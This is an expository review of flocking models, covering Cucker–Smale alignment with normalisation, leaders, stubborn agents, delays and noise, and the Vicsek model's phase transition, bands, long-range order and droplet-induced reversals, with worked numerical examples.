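Agents can influence each other too weakly even when every agent influences every other. In *A New Model for Self-Organized Dynamics and Its Flocking Behavior*, Motsch and Tadmor (2011) object that the Cucker–Smale model divides each agent's influence by the total number of agents, so the members of a small group almost stop aligning with each other if a large group is far away.

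Suppose ten agents fly close together, and 990 others are so distant that their influence is practically zero. Each of the ten responds to the other nine at full weight but divides the summed influence by 1,000, the total number of agents. Velocity differences among the ten therefore decay at the rate K/100, whereas without the distant agents the rate would be K.

Motsch and Tadmor divide by the total influence that an agent receives:

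dv_i/dt = K Σ_j ψ(|x_j − x_i|)(v_j − v_i) / Σ_k ψ(|x_k − x_i|)

The sum in the denominator includes agent i itself, with weight 1. For each of the ten agents, this sum is about 10 whether or not the distant group exists, and the differences between their velocities decay at the rate K. A distant group does not affect them under Vicsek's rule either, because each agent averages only over its neighbours.

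The new model loses the symmetry of the Cucker–Smale model, so two agents can influence each other by different amounts. In an example with three agents, two are side by side at velocity 0, with weight 1 between them, and the third flies at velocity 1, so far away that its weight with each of them is 0.1. In the Cucker–Smale model with K = 1, the two accelerate at 0.033 each and the third at −0.067, which adds up to zero. In the new model, each of the two divides by its total weight, 2.1 including itself, and accelerates at 0.048, while the third divides by 1.2 and accelerates at −0.167. The average velocity now falls, because the third agent slows down by more than the other two together speed up.

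The final velocity is therefore no longer the initial average. Motsch and Tadmor showed only that it lies within the range spanned by the initial velocities, and left open whether one can calculate it from the starting state.

They proved that agents flock from any starting positions and velocities if the integral of ψ² diverges, which for the weight used here means β ≤ 1/4. The stricter limit comes from their method, which gives the same result for the original Cucker–Smale model. The earlier argument about the two agents whose velocities differ most works here up to β = 1/2. It only needs every weight to be at least ψ(D_X)/N, where D_X is the largest distance between two agents. The normalised weights meet this condition because the sum in their denominator is never more than N.

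If agents influence each other only within a finite distance, both models can still flock from suitable initial conditions. Motsch and Tadmor called the general case the main remaining challenge, because it requires tracking which agents are connected.

### One-way influence

Influence can also be one-way. In *Cucker-Smale Flocking under Hierarchical Leadership*, Shen (2006) ranked the agents from 0 to k, with agent 0 at the top. Every other agent responds to at least one agent ranked above it and to none ranked below. Shen proved that for β below 1/2, the velocities converge exponentially from any initial positions and velocities. Since no agent influences agent 0, the rest of the flock converges to its velocity.

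The energy proof for all-to-all influence does not work here because the sum of squared deviations from the average can grow. Suppose agent 0 flies at velocity 1 and three followers in a chain start at velocity 0, so the sum is 0.75. If the first follower is close to agent 0 and the other two are far behind, the first nearly reaches velocity 1 before the others have changed much, and the sum rises towards 1. Shen instead considers the agents in order of rank and shows that once an agent's leaders have almost settled, the agent must settle too.

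Shen also let agent 0 accelerate freely, as long as its acceleration fades at least as fast as (1 + t)^(−μ), with μ larger than the number of followers k. Velocity differences then shrink at least as fast as (1 + t)^(−(μ−k)). With four followers and μ = 6, the guaranteed rate is (1 + t)^(−2). For a given μ, adding followers slows the guaranteed rate, though it may not slow the flock's actual convergence.

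A hierarchy is a special case of a graph with a *spanning tree*, in which at least one agent influences all others, directly or through intermediaries. Without a spanning tree, at least two subgroups receive no influence from outside, so nothing forces them to agree. *Global Existence and Emergent Dynamics of Singular Cucker-Smale Model on General Digraphs* (Jung, Kang and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier results for weights that stay finite, like ψ. On a line, a spanning tree guarantees flocking from any initial positions and velocities if the integral of the weight diverges. In higher dimensions, the known results also require conditions on the initial positions and velocities.

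Jung and colleagues studied weights of the form r^(−α), which become infinite as two agents meet. They proved that a group with a spanning tree flocks if its initial velocity differences are below an explicit limit. This limit contains the factor N^(−h), where N is the number of agents and h is the depth of the shallowest spanning tree, meaning the number of links from its top to its most distant agent. For 100 agents and h = 3, the factor is one millionth, so the theorem covers only groups whose velocities already nearly match.

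### One agent that never adjusts

Suppose agent 0 keeps the velocity u forever, while the other N − 1 follow the Cucker–Smale rule. Consider first a constant weight of 1, and let m be the average velocity of the others. Their influences on each other cancel in pairs, which leaves

dm/dt = (K/N)(u − m)

The gap between the other agents' mean velocity m and the stubborn agent's velocity u shrinks as exp(−Kt/N), while differences among the other agents shrink as exp(−Kt). With 100 agents and K = 1, those differences shrink by 63% in 1 time unit, but the gap to u takes 100 time units to shrink by the same percentage. The other agents therefore align with each other first, then slowly turn together to match the stubborn agent.

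When the weight ψ falls with distance, agent 0 pulls the two agents whose velocities differ most towards its own velocity u, or is one of the two and pulls the other. Their velocity difference, D_V, therefore falls at a rate of at least (K/N)ψ(D_X)D_V. This is the inequality for mutual influence with K/N in place of K, so for β ≤ 1/2 every agent's velocity converges to u from any starting positions and velocities.

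A flock can take a very long time to match the velocity of a stubborn agent, one that never adjusts. Suppose 100 agents start at one point and move at speed 1, with 99 flying east and the stubborn agent flying north. With K = 1 and β = 0.25, the flock does turn north, but by then the stubborn agent is about 5,100 units away. With β = 1, alignment can reduce the relative speed of 1.41 by at most (1/100)(π/2) ≈ 0.016, so the flock barely turns and the stubborn agent leaves it behind.

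Motsch and Tadmor define a leader as an agent whose influence on every other agent does not shrink as the group grows. If such a leader keeps a fixed velocity, the time the others take to follow it need not increase with N. For the simplified Vicsek rule, Jadbabaie and colleagues proved that all agents adopt the heading of a leader whose own heading is fixed if the combined links over each successive bounded time interval connect them to it. The followers need not be connected to each other except through the leader.

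### Two stubborn agents and one follower

Let two stubborn agents fly along a line at velocities −1 and 1, and let a single follower respond to both. All three start at position 0, and K = 3, so that K/N = 1. If the follower is at x with velocity v, its distances from the stubborn agents are t + x and t − x, and

dv/dt = ψ(t − x)(1 − v) − ψ(t + x)(1 + v)

With a constant weight of 1, this is dv/dt = −2v, and the follower settles at velocity 0, which differs by 1 from each stubborn agent's velocity. The velocity variance then stays at (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3. More generally, if the stubborn velocities differ by d, the follower ends up d/2 from each, and the variance is d²/6. Stronger coupling makes the follower settle sooner but does not reduce the final variance.

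If the weight falls with distance, one can still solve for v. The factor 1 − v is the rate at which the distance t − x grows, and 1 + v is the rate for t + x. With Ψ(r) for the area under the weight curve from 0 to r, this gives

v(t) = v(0) + Ψ(t − x) − Ψ(t + x)

For β < 1/2, Ψ grows without limit. Because v stays between −1 and 1, the two areas must remain close in size, which is possible only if x becomes small compared with t. The follower's velocity again tends to 0, even though both stubborn agents move ever farther away.

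For β = 1, both areas approach π/2 and cancel, so the follower ends up with the velocity it started with. If its initial velocity was 0.5, the variance settles at 0.72.

The follower can also join one of the stubborn agents. If it starts at velocity 0 beside the agent that flies at 1, with the other stubborn agent 10 units behind, the same calculation for β = 1 shows that the follower reaches velocity 1 and stays about 2 units behind its neighbour. Those two form a flock, and the third agent drifts away.

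Weights that become infinite at zero distance prevent collisions when all agents influence each other and α ≥ 1. But if two stubborn agents fly towards each other on a line and never slow down, a follower between them cannot avoid a collision. Jung and colleagues proved that collisions are possible on a line whenever some connected part of the graph contains two agents that no other agent in that part influences.

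### Delays and communication failures

Even agents willing to adjust may receive information late, or not at all. Continelli (2025), in *A note on the Cucker-Smale model with time delay and communication failures*, studied both problems together:

dv_i/dt = (s(t)/(N − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} ψ(|x_i(t) − x_j(t − τ)|)(v_j(t − τ) − v_i(t))

Each agent responds to the others' positions and velocities from a time τ earlier. The delay may vary but has an upper limit. The factor s(t) is 1 when communication works, 0 when it fails, and in between when it is weakened. This factor is the same for all pairs, so all links fail together.

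A delay alone breaks the conservation of the average velocity. Suppose two agents have been flying at velocity 1, and one suddenly speeds up to 3. The faster agent starts slowing down immediately, but the other still responds to the old velocity and does not accelerate. The average falls until the slower agent receives the new velocity.

Continelli proved that the agents still flock from any initial conditions if β ≤ 1/2 and, for some positive constants T and c, the integral of s over every time window of length T is at least c. Communication that works for one minute in every hour meets this condition. The delay can be any length, provided it is bounded. Velocity differences decay exponentially at a rate that does not depend on the number of agents.

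However, the proof guarantees only extremely slow convergence. If communication works for 1 time unit in every 10 and the delay is at most 1, the guaranteed reduction in the differences is less than one part in a billion every 30 time units. With no delay and a constant weight of 1, the differences would fall by at least 63% every 10 time units.

This condition does not depend on how the agents move, unlike Jadbabaie and colleagues' condition, so an engineer who knows how reliable a radio link is can check it in advance. It does not cover links that fail separately. Continelli notes that earlier work allows different delays for different pairs, and agents that never communicate directly, but that the decay rate then depends on the number of agents.

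## How much noise can a Vicsek flock tolerate?

A Vicsek flock can keep a common direction despite strong noise. In large simulations with 2 agents per unit area and a speed of 0.5, order disappears only when the random turns reach about 86° to either side. Physicists argued for years over whether order disappears gradually or abruptly at this limit.

### The 1995 simulations

Vicsek and his colleagues simulated groups of 40, 100, 400, 4,000 and 10,000 agents at a speed of 0.03, in squares with sides from 3.1 to 50. As they lowered the noise, polar order Φ rose smoothly from a low value to nearly 1. Vicsek and colleagues extrapolated the results to an infinite group and put the critical noise at η = 2.9 ± 0.05, which allows random turns of up to 83° to either side. (They give the density as 0.4, but the numbers of agents and the sizes of the squares come to about 4, so 0.4 is probably a misprint.)

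Just below the critical noise η_c, Φ grew roughly as (η_c − η)^0.45, so halving the distance to η_c multiplies Φ by 0.73. In another series, the team fixed the noise at η = 2 in a square of side 20 and raised the density. Φ grew as the distance above a critical density, raised to the power 0.35. The two exponents had uncertainties of 0.07 and 0.06, so they could be equal, as an analogy with magnets suggested. Both depend on the assumed critical values, which the team chose to bring the data as close as possible to a straight line on a logarithmic plot.

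Growth of this kind is characteristic of a continuous transition, in which Φ rises from zero without a jump. The power law also held over a wider range of noise in larger groups, which Vicsek and colleagues took as further support. They wrote that only "an extremely unusual crossover" could change this tendency.

### Why larger groups changed the answer

In *Onset of collective and cohesive motion*, Grégoire and Chaté (2004) concluded that the transition is always discontinuous and only looks continuous in small systems. They simulated about 33,000 agents in squares with sides of 512, at a density of 1/8 and a speed of 0.5. Near the critical noise, Φ clustered around two values, one low and one high, and seldom fell between them.

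They also used a statistic called the Binder cumulant:

G = 1 − ⟨Φ⁴⟩ / (3⟨Φ²⟩²)

The angle brackets stand for averages over time. G is about 2/3 in an ordered group and 1/3 in a disordered one, but it can fall below zero if the group switches between order and disorder. Suppose Φ is 0.5 for a tenth of the time and nearly zero otherwise. Then ⟨Φ²⟩ is 0.025, ⟨Φ⁴⟩ is 0.00625, and G is −2.3. In Grégoire and Chaté's simulations, G developed a dip below zero as the system grew.

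Chaté, Ginelli and colleagues (2007), in *Collective motion of self-propelled particles interacting without cohesion*, worked out how large a system has to be for the dip to appear. At a density of 2 and a speed of 0.5, the sides of the square have to reach about 128, which again means about 33,000 agents. With 8,000 agents, the transition still looks continuous. With 131,000 agents close to the critical noise, Φ jumps up and down during a single run.

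The jump appears only in squares of at least this size because order near the transition comes in bands, which are dense, ordered stripes that travel through a sparse, disordered background. A band lies across the direction of motion and moves at nearly the speed of a single agent. Its width is about the same as this minimum size, so it doesn't fit in a smaller square.

Bands can exist because the noise that agents tolerate depends on density. An agent with many neighbours averages over many headings, so their errors largely cancel. A dense region can therefore stay ordered at a noise level that destroys order in a sparse one. Chaté and colleagues found that in sparse groups the critical noise grows as the square root of the density, so cutting the density to a quarter halves it. They explain this by arguing that the distance an agent travels to its next neighbour must be shorter than the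 distance over which noise makes it lose its direction.

### Do the type of noise and the speed matter?

Grégoire and Chaté had also tried a different kind of noise. In the original model, an agent computes the average heading correctly and then turns by a random angle (angular noise). In their variant, the agent misperceives its neighbours, so the sum from which it computes its heading includes a random vector (vectorial noise).

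Suppose the random vector has length 0.6 after dividing by the number of neighbours. If all neighbours fly the same way, their average heading vector has length 1, and the noise can turn the agent by at most 37°. If the neighbours are so disordered that their average has length 0.3, the agent may fly in any direction. Order therefore weakens the effect of vectorial noise, and this weaker effect strengthens order. With this noise, the jump was already visible with about 2,000 agents.

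In *Phase transitions in systems of self-propelled agents and related network models*, Aldana, Dossetti and colleagues (2007) argued that angular and vectorial noise lead to different transitions. They replaced the moving agents with a fixed network, in which each member averages the headings of K others chosen at random. Order appeared continuously with angular noise but abruptly with vectorial noise. They calculated that, for large K, both order and disorder are stable when the random vector's length is between 0.5 and 0.672, so the outcome depends on the starting state. Simulations with 100,000 members and K = 20 agreed well with the calculation.

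The network was meant to represent very fast agents, which meet new neighbours at every step. Chaté and colleagues accepted the result for networks but not for flocks. In larger systems with angular noise, they found a jump even at a speed of 20. Agents in the network also have no positions, so they cannot form bands.

In the Vicsek group's reply, *New aspects of the continuous phase transition in the scalar noise model*, Nagy, Daruka and Vicsek (2007) found a continuous transition at speeds up to 0.1, the range they considered realistic for birds and bacteria. At speeds of 0.3 and above, they did see bands, but attributed them to the periodic boundaries. The bands travelled parallel to the sides or diagonally in a square cell, and followed the directions of the hexagon in a hexagonal cell.

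The boundaries clearly influence which way bands travel, but this does not show that the boundaries create the bands. Chaté and colleagues still saw bands after replacing one pair of periodic boundaries with reflecting walls. They also offered a simpler explanation for the apparent change at low speed. Nagy and colleagues had kept the noise fixed while lowering the speed, and at a speed of about 0.1 this takes the group out of the ordered state.

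Grégoire and Chaté's 2004 simulation also differed from the original model in moving each agent along its new heading instead of its old one. When Nagy and colleagues repeated the simulation with the original rule, Φ had only one preferred value. The choice of rule may affect the results at a given system size, but it cannot cause the bands, because Duan and colleagues also found them in continuous time, where the two rules are the same.

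The evidence now favours Grégoire and Chaté, though no one has tested every speed directly. The system size needed to see a jump rises steeply as agents slow down. Chaté and colleagues could follow the jump only down to a speed of 0.05, so a jump at 0.03, the speed in the original simulations, is an extrapolation. *Self-Propelled Collective Motion with Multiplicative Scalar Noise* (2024) likewise treats the continuous transition as an effect of small systems. It presents a variant of the noise for which a square of side 128 is large enough to show a jump at low speed and density.

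### Gas, bands and liquid

According to Duan and colleagues, increasing noise first breaks up a uniform ordered state, which physicists call a liquid, into bands, and at still higher noise the bands dissolve into a disordered gas. Both sides had assumed a direct transition from order to disorder. In a square of limited size, the last band forms or dissolves as a whole, which makes Φ jump.

The results of Chaté and colleagues for a density of 2 and a speed of 0.5 give the approximate limits. The table gives the noise both on the 1995 scale and on that of Duan and colleagues, which differ by a factor of 2π:

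| η as in 1995 | η as in Duan and colleagues | Largest random turn | State of a large system |
|---|---|---|---|
| below about 1.9 | below about 0.3 | up to 54° | uniform ordered liquid |
| about 1.9 to 3.0 | about 0.3 to 0.48 | 54° to 86° | bands in a disordered gas |
| above 3.0 | above 0.48 | over 86° | disordered gas |

The names come from a comparison with vapour and water. When vapour is compressed at a fixed temperature, some of it condenses, and further compression produces more water without changing the density of either. In the Vicsek model, noise corresponds to temperature. Solon, Chaté and Tailleur (2014) developed this comparison in *From Phase to Micro-Phase Separation in Flocking Models*. At a given noise, the gas has a fixed density and every band has the same profile. Adding agents produces more bands, whereas water would collect in one large body.

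Duan and colleagues found that this holds only for part of the range. In simulations with up to hundreds of millions of agents, trains of bands also crossed each other at an angle. At strong noise, single bands grew hundreds of times wider than the interaction radius, but broke up once they were long enough. Close to the liquid side, patterns of bands coexisted with a large region of uniform liquid. It is still unknown whether even the ordinary thin bands survive in an infinite system. The bands, and the liquid in part of its range, are at least metastable. A metastable state survives small fluctuations, but a large enough disturbance can destroy it.

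Even the uniform liquid has larger density fluctuations than an ordinary gas. In a gas, the number of particles in a region that holds 10,000 on average typically varies by about 100, the square root of the average. Chaté and colleagues found that in the ordered liquid this variation grows as the average number raised to the power 0.8. With the same prefactor, the variation would be about 1,600 particles.

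### Why order is possible across a plane

If Vicsek agents turned but never moved, they would closely resemble the XY magnet, a standard physics model in which arrows at fixed positions align with their neighbours while heat disturbs them. In two dimensions, the Mermin–Wagner theorem rules out long-range order in this magnet at any temperature above zero. Long-range order means that even the most distant parts of an arbitrarily large system tend to point the same way.

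The magnet loses its order through gradual bends. If the direction changes by 90° over a row of 1,000 arrows, neighbouring arrows differ by only 0.09°, so alignment between neighbours does little to straighten the bend. Heat keeps producing such bends on all scales, and in two dimensions their combined effect grows without limit as the system gets larger.

The theorem applies only to systems in thermal equilibrium, and moving agents are not in equilibrium. *How birds fly together* (Tu and Toner, 1995) describes a flock as a fluid with a density and a velocity at each point. The essential difference from the magnet model is a term for how agents carry their velocity with them as they move. In two dimensions, this term makes fluctuations approach a finite value as the flock gets larger, instead of growing without limit, so the flock can keep a common direction at any size.

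Toner and Tu (1998), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools: A Quantitative Theory of Flocking*, give the physical reason. If part of a flock veers 10° off course, it moves 0.17 units sideways and falls only 0.015 units behind for every unit it travels. It therefore soon meets agents that used to be far away, and they align with each other. Larger differences in direction bring more distant agents into contact, and the resulting alignment reduces those differences.

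In a magnet, information passes only between neighbours, so a disturbance 100 times as wide takes 10,000 times as long to die out. In Toner and Tu's theory of two-dimensional flocks, the time grows as the width to the power 1.2, at least for disturbances that travel across the direction of flight, so a disturbance 100 times as wide takes only about 250 times as long.

Mahault, Ginelli and Chaté (2019), in *Quantitative Assessment of the Toner and Tu Theory of Polar Flocks*, simulated very large Vicsek systems and confirmed the theory's main result, long-range order, but some exponents differed from the predictions. Fluctuations along and across the direction of motion were also more alike at large distances than the theory implies. *Finite-Time Orientational Relaxation Restructures Collective Motion in Polar Active Matter* (2026) reports that, in a related model, Φ levels off as the number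 of agents grows, at a value between 0.79 and 0.96 that depends on how fast agents align.

Experimental evidence also comes from *Deciphering long-range order in active matter* (2023), which describes flocks of Janus particles, tiny spheres that have two different halves and propel themselves in an electric field. Their polar order fell more slowly with distance than a power law, as expected for true long-range order. This held only up to the scale at which currents in the opposite direction appeared, and some measured exponents differed from those of the Vicsek model.

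### What a few hundred agents can show

Learning experiments usually involve a few hundred agents at most. A group of 300 agents at a density of 2 fills a square with sides of about 12, a tenth of the size at which the jump appears when the speed is 0.5. With the original rule, Φ will decline smoothly in such a group as noise increases, even if it jumps in larger systems. The curve therefore cannot show whether the transition is continuous, and the noise level at which Φ falls most steeply applies only to that group size.

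The curve also does not end at zero, because random headings give a Φ of about 1/√N, which is 0.06 for 300 agents and 0.18 for 30. In *Active-learning mapping of the Vicsek model phase diagram*, Bai and Le (2026) treated a simulation as disordered if its average Φ was below 0.12. This was safe because their smallest groups had about 1,600 agents, for which random headings give 0.025. But random headings would typically exceed that threshold in groups of fewer than about 70 agents. Researchers who compare a learned policy with chance should therefore measure Φ for random headings at their own group size.

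Moderate values of Φ are ambiguous even in larger groups. Bai and Le point out that a Φ between 0.12 and 0.8 could come from a band in a disordered gas or from weak order everywhere, and that telling them apart requires looking at local density and local order.

A small change in the rule can also make a jump visible in a small system. Jin and Dong (2025), in *Role of Random Interaction Connection in the Order Transition of Active Matter*, used a system size and speed from the 1995 paper and found that Φ still increased smoothly with density. They also fixed the density at 4 and let each pair of neighbours interact only with a certain probability. Raising that probability from 0.1% to 0.5% increased Φ from 0.02 to 0.76. The transition was discontinuous, and a band formed. A learned policy may also ignore some neighbours, so it may not respond to noise as the Vicsek rule does.

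### Noise in the Cucker–Smale model

One can add noise to the Cucker–Smale model by randomly changing each agent's velocity. If every agent receives the same change at the same time, as when a gust hits the whole flock equally, the change doesn't affect the differences between their velocities, so the flock changes course but stays together.

Separate random changes of constant strength, called additive noise, prevent exact agreement. Suppose the communication weight is always 1 and the group is large. For one component w of an agent's deviation from the average velocity,

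dw = −K w dt + √(2σ) dW

Here σ sets the strength of the noise, and W is a Brownian motion, the sum of many small, independent changes. Alignment and noise balance when the variance of w reaches σ/K. With K = 1 and σ = 0.01, an agent's velocity typically differs from the average by 0.1 in each direction.

The velocity differences thus stay bounded on average, but the distances between agents grow without limit. After a long time t, an agent's distance from the group's centre in each direction is typically √(2σt)/K, or 14 units at t = 10,000. If the weight falls with distance, alignment weakens as the agents spread out, and the velocity differences have no fixed bound either.

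Du and Zhou (2022), in *Flocking and concentration behavior for the stochastic Cucker-Smale system*, studied multiplicative noise, which is proportional to an agent's deviation from the average velocity and so disappears as the agents agree. All agents share the same Brownian motion. With a constant weight of 1 and no other forces, the equation is

dw = −K w dt + √(2σ) w dW

and its solution is

w(t) = w(0) exp(−(K + σ)t + √(2σ) W(t))

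W(t) typically grows only as √t, so the term −(K + σ)t eventually dominates, and w tends to zero with probability 1 however strong the noise is. But the average of w² over many runs changes as exp(−2(K − σ)t), which grows if σ is larger than K. With K = 1 and σ = 2, a typical run converges roughly as exp(−3t), while rare runs with very large deviations make the average of w² grow as exp(2t).

Du and Zhou added a force that pulls every agent towards a fixed point. They proved that all velocity differences and all distances then vanish with probability 1 if Kψ_m > σ, where ψ_m is a positive minimum of the communication weight. When β > 0, the weight (1 + r²)^(−β) has no positive minimum over all distances, so the theorem covers it only if there is a limit on how far apart the agents can get.

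They describe their simulations as confirming the theorem, but they used K = 100 and σ = 200, which violate its condition. The 100 agents converged anyway, both with a constant weight and with β = 0.25. These runs and the solution above suggest that the condition is stricter than necessary.

Du and Zhou found that, in the mean-field limit, strong multiplicative noise can drive the group apart. In two dimensions, with the group's total mass set to 1, the combined variance of positions and velocities shrinks exponentially if Kψ_m is above 2σ and grows exponentially if K times the largest weight is below 2σ.

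## Can a small opposing group destroy an ordered flock?

A small opposing group can reverse a Vicsek flock a hundred times its size, but only if the noise is strong enough. Physicists test this by placing a dense droplet of agents that head the opposite way in an ordered flock and watching whether the droplet dissolves or grows. These agents follow the same rule as all the others, so the flock can turn them around, unlike stubborn agents, which never change their heading.

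### The droplet test

In *Small Obstacle in a Large Polar Flock*, Codina, Mahault and colleagues (2021) first tested a fixed, round obstacle. They simulated about 2 million Vicsek agents at a density of 2 in a square of side 1,024. They used vectorial noise, which means each agent added a random vector to the average heading of its neighbours. An obstacle 22 units wide repeatedly turned the whole flock around. Each time, a dense group heading the wrong way formed at the rear of the obstacle, recruited other agents as it moved off, and grew into a curved band that swept through the whole square.

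At low noise, an obstacle causes reversals too rarely to observe, so the team inserted the opposing group by hand. One such group, or droplet, had 20,000 agents, just under 1% of the flock, in a circle about 12 units wide, which made it 90 times as dense as the flock. Although the droplet is a tiny minority overall, it is a large majority at its edge, where a flock agent has about 280 droplet agents within its interaction radius and only about 3 from the flock. The flock agent therefore turns round and joins the droplet.

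The chance of a reversal rose from 0 to 1 as the noise increased. Codina and colleagues varied the droplet's size and density and could reverse the flock when the random vector was as short as about 0.40, but no shorter, however dense the droplet. A vector of length 0.40 can turn an agent by at most 24° if its neighbours are perfectly aligned. The uniform ordered state exists up to a length of about 0.56, or 34°, so droplets can reverse the flock only in the noisier part of that range.

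Codina and colleagues showed that reversals do not depend on random fluctuations by reproducing them with deterministic equations for the distribution of headings at each point. These equations also had a sharp noise limit. In the simpler equations of Toner and Tu's theory, every droplet they tried split into two wings and faded. That theory, which predicts long-range order in flocks, therefore seems to leave out a process that can destroy that order.

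In the square of side 1,024, the flock usually re-formed after a reversal, so polar order Φ dipped and recovered. With about 34 million agents and an obstacle 35 units wide, bands kept colliding and setting off new ones, and the flock almost never became uniform again. The average Φ fell as the system grew. Codina and colleagues infer that a single obstacle would destroy order completely in an infinite flock. However, they could measure this decline only near a vector length of 0.5, where reversals are most frequent.

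### Flocks with only two directions

Benvegnen, Granek and colleagues (2023), in *Metastability of Discrete-Symmetry Flocks*, applied the same test to the active Ising model. Its agents sit on a grid and can head only left or right. They move in that direction, hop at random to neighbouring sites, and tend to adopt the majority direction at their own site.

Benvegnen and colleagues found that a large enough droplet grew and reversed the flock at every setting they tried in the ordered state. Lowering the noise reduced the required droplet radius slightly, whereas in the Vicsek model that radius rises steeply as the noise falls.

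A droplet grows because flock agents that meet its front turn round and join it. Suppose the droplet moves right and the flock left, both at speed 1, and the droplet is three times as dense. If the front moves right at speed c, it meets flock agents at a rate proportional to c + 1. These agents fill the gap between the front and the droplet's original agents. The gap grows at speed c − 1, and filling it at the droplet's density takes agents at a rate proportional to 3(c − 1). The two rates are equal when c = 2, so the front moves twice as fast as any agent. The rear moves at speed 1, so the droplet lengthens by 1 unit per unit of time. It also spreads sideways and leaves a sparse, disordered trail.

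When random hopping was slow, such droplets also formed by chance. The average wait for one fell as 1/L², where L is the system's side length, so doubling L cut the wait to a quarter. Benvegnen and colleagues conclude that the ordered state is metastable at every noise level, meaning that a large enough flock will eventually break up without any outside disturbance. *Metastability of Constant-Density Flocks* (2022) reports roughly the same dependence on size for flocks whose density cannot vary, where star-shaped defects called asters destroy the order.

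It is less certain what replaces the order. Woo and Noh (2024), in *Motility-Induced Pinning in Flocking System with Discrete Symmetry*, started a two-direction flock of about 134 million agents in perfect order and saw it break up into droplets of limited size. At stronger alignment, the fronts between opposing groups stopped moving because agents that crossed one switched direction at once, went back, and switched again, repeatedly. These frozen fronts could still grow until they spanned the system, which also prevents a common direction. Woo and Noh established this only for random hopping that is slow compared with directed motion. With faster hopping, some large systems had not settled after 100 million simulation steps, so their final state is unknown.

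### Why turning sideways protects a flock

Granek, Chaté and colleagues (2026), in *How Continuous Symmetry Stabilizes the Ordered Phase of Polar Flocks*, explain why Vicsek flocks resist droplets at low noise and two-direction flocks do not. The average heading changes from right to left across the front of a droplet. In a two-direction flock, it must pass through zero, in a strip where as many agents head right as left. Alignment works against such a strip, but the flock cannot avoid one because its agents can head only right or left.

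When agents can turn freely, their average heading can swing from right to left through north or south while neighbours stay roughly aligned. If a few agents at the front turn slightly north, alignment therefore amplifies the turn, and the resulting sideways motion breaks up the front.

If the agents turned but never moved, the lean would always prevail. But a droplet's front keeps advancing, and the ordered agents around the lean absorb it after the front has passed. The outcome depends on whether the lean grows faster than the front moves away.

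The Vicsek model is hard to analyse, so Granek and colleagues used a grid model in which agents can have any heading and align with others at the same site. Two numbers control the result. T, which the physicists call temperature, measures noise relative to alignment, and in a dense system order is possible only below T = 1/2. The Péclet number, Pe, compares directed motion with random hopping:

Pe = v²/(γD)

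Here v is the agents' speed, γ is the rate at which they adjust their headings, and D measures how fast random hopping spreads them out. In the time 1/γ, an agent travels a distance v/γ by directed motion and about √(D/γ) by random hopping. Pe is the square of the ratio of the first distance to the second, so at Pe = 4 directed motion takes an agent twice as far as hopping does.

Three times decide whether the front survives. The last column gives their values exactly at the limit for Pe = 0.4, with γ = D = 1:

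| Time | Meaning | Value at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| t_turn | time in which a sideways lean grows substantially | 5 |
| t_travel | time in which the front advances by its own width | 10 |
| t_diff | time before the front's advance outruns the spread of the lean by random hopping | 10 |

The front breaks up if

1/t_turn > 1/t_travel + 1/t_diff

The left side is the rate at which the lean grows, and the right side is the rate at which the front escapes from it. In the table, the two rates are equal, since 1/5 = 1/10 + 1/10.

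For small Pe, one can turn this into a limit on the noise. The growth rate 1/t_turn is 2γα, where α = 1/(2T) − 1, so it increases as T falls. At the limit, each of the two rates on the right is v²/(4D). The balance is then 2γα = v²/(2D), or α = Pe/4, and solving for T gives approximately

T_c = 1/2 − Pe/8

For Pe = 0.4, T_c is 0.45. The front breaks apart below this value and keeps advancing between 0.45 and 0.5. T_c is lower for faster agents because the front has less time to tilt.

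The formula applies to a flat band of opposing agents that spans the whole system. Round droplets can also evaporate from their sides, so they disappear at some noise levels where a flat band would survive.

Granek and colleagues tested round droplets on a grid of 1,000 by 3,000 sites with about 9 million agents, at Pe = 3.0. At T = 0.34, a droplet of radius 20 grew. At T = 0.31, a droplet of radius 60 evaporated, even though it had about 3.4 million agents, more than a third as many as the flock. The simulations support the existence of a noise limit, but they don't confirm the formula's value of 0.125, because Pe = 3.0 is far outside the formula's range.

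In *Consequence of anisotropy on flocking*, Karmakar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) studied cases between these two extremes by restricting Vicsek agents to a fixed number of equally spaced directions. Droplets with a radius of 5 and ten times the flock's density reversed flocks with 6 directions and with 16. But regardless of the number of directions, no droplet reversed a flock when the noise strength η was below about 2.2 on the 1995 scale, which allows random turns of up to 63°.

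Benvegnen and colleagues had expected their result to apply broadly to flocks with a limited set of directions. Karmakar and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, perhaps because agents with as few as six directions can still turn around in stages. But Karmakar and colleagues ran only 20 simulations per setting, so they could have missed rare reversals at low noise.

### Band patterns can break up too

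Duan and colleagues draw a new phase diagram of the Vicsek model that accounts for droplets. It separates the range where liquid and bands coexist from the range with only bands, and it also splits the liquid phase in two. Droplets die out in the liquid at weak noise, but closer to the band region a large enough droplet can destroy the liquid's order.

The bands can form many patterns. In some runs, trains of bands moved in opposite directions in neighbouring lanes, for example with ten bands going up and thirteen going down. Φ is then low, although nearly every agent in a band is aligned with its neighbours. Only one of 24 runs from random starts produced such lanes. Once formed, they lasted throughout the observed period, up to about 100 million steps, except that very long lanes buckled and broke up.

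At strong noise and high density, Duan and colleagues also saw narrow, sparse strips travelling through a dense liquid, the reverse of ordinary bands. They made stable patterns with bands crossing at right angles or moving in three directions at once by cutting bands out of one simulation and pasting them into another.

To test whether such patterns survive a local disturbance, they placed a block of opposing agents, 32 units wide and 5 deep, in a system of 38,400 by 9,600 units with about 295 million agents. They tested parallel bands and crossing bands. In both cases the block grew into a droplet much like those in the liquid, and within 10,000 time units it was spreading at a constant speed. It spread faster through the crossing bands. In another simulation, with about 32 million agents at η ≈ 2.7, an opposing front formed by chance and destroyed the order, although no block had been inserted.

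Duan and colleagues infer from these simulations that at least part of the band region would be disordered in an infinite system, with bands colliding chaotically forever. In such a system, even an extremely rare disturbance happens somewhere. They leave open whether the whole region would be disordered. Where bands are few and far apart, the agents of a droplet might scatter in the gas before they reach the next band, and that band could then overcome them.

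### What "stable" means in the two models

In the Cucker–Smale model without noise, a small opposing group cannot reverse the flock. If 990 agents fly at velocity 1 and ten at −1, the average velocity is 0.98 and never changes. When the decay exponent β is 1/2 or less, all 1,000 agents end up at that velocity, regardless of where the ten start or how densely packed they are. At equal speeds, the opposing group would have to outnumber the rest to reverse the flock.

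If β is above 1/2, the opposing group may instead leave the flock. Suppose β = 1, K = 1 and all 1,000 agents start at one point. The relative velocity of the two groups then obeys the same equation as that of two single agents, so it falls from 2 to about 0.43. The ten opposing agents turn round but reach a velocity of only about 0.55, while the others fly at 0.98, so the ten fall farther and farther behind. The main flock hardly changes.

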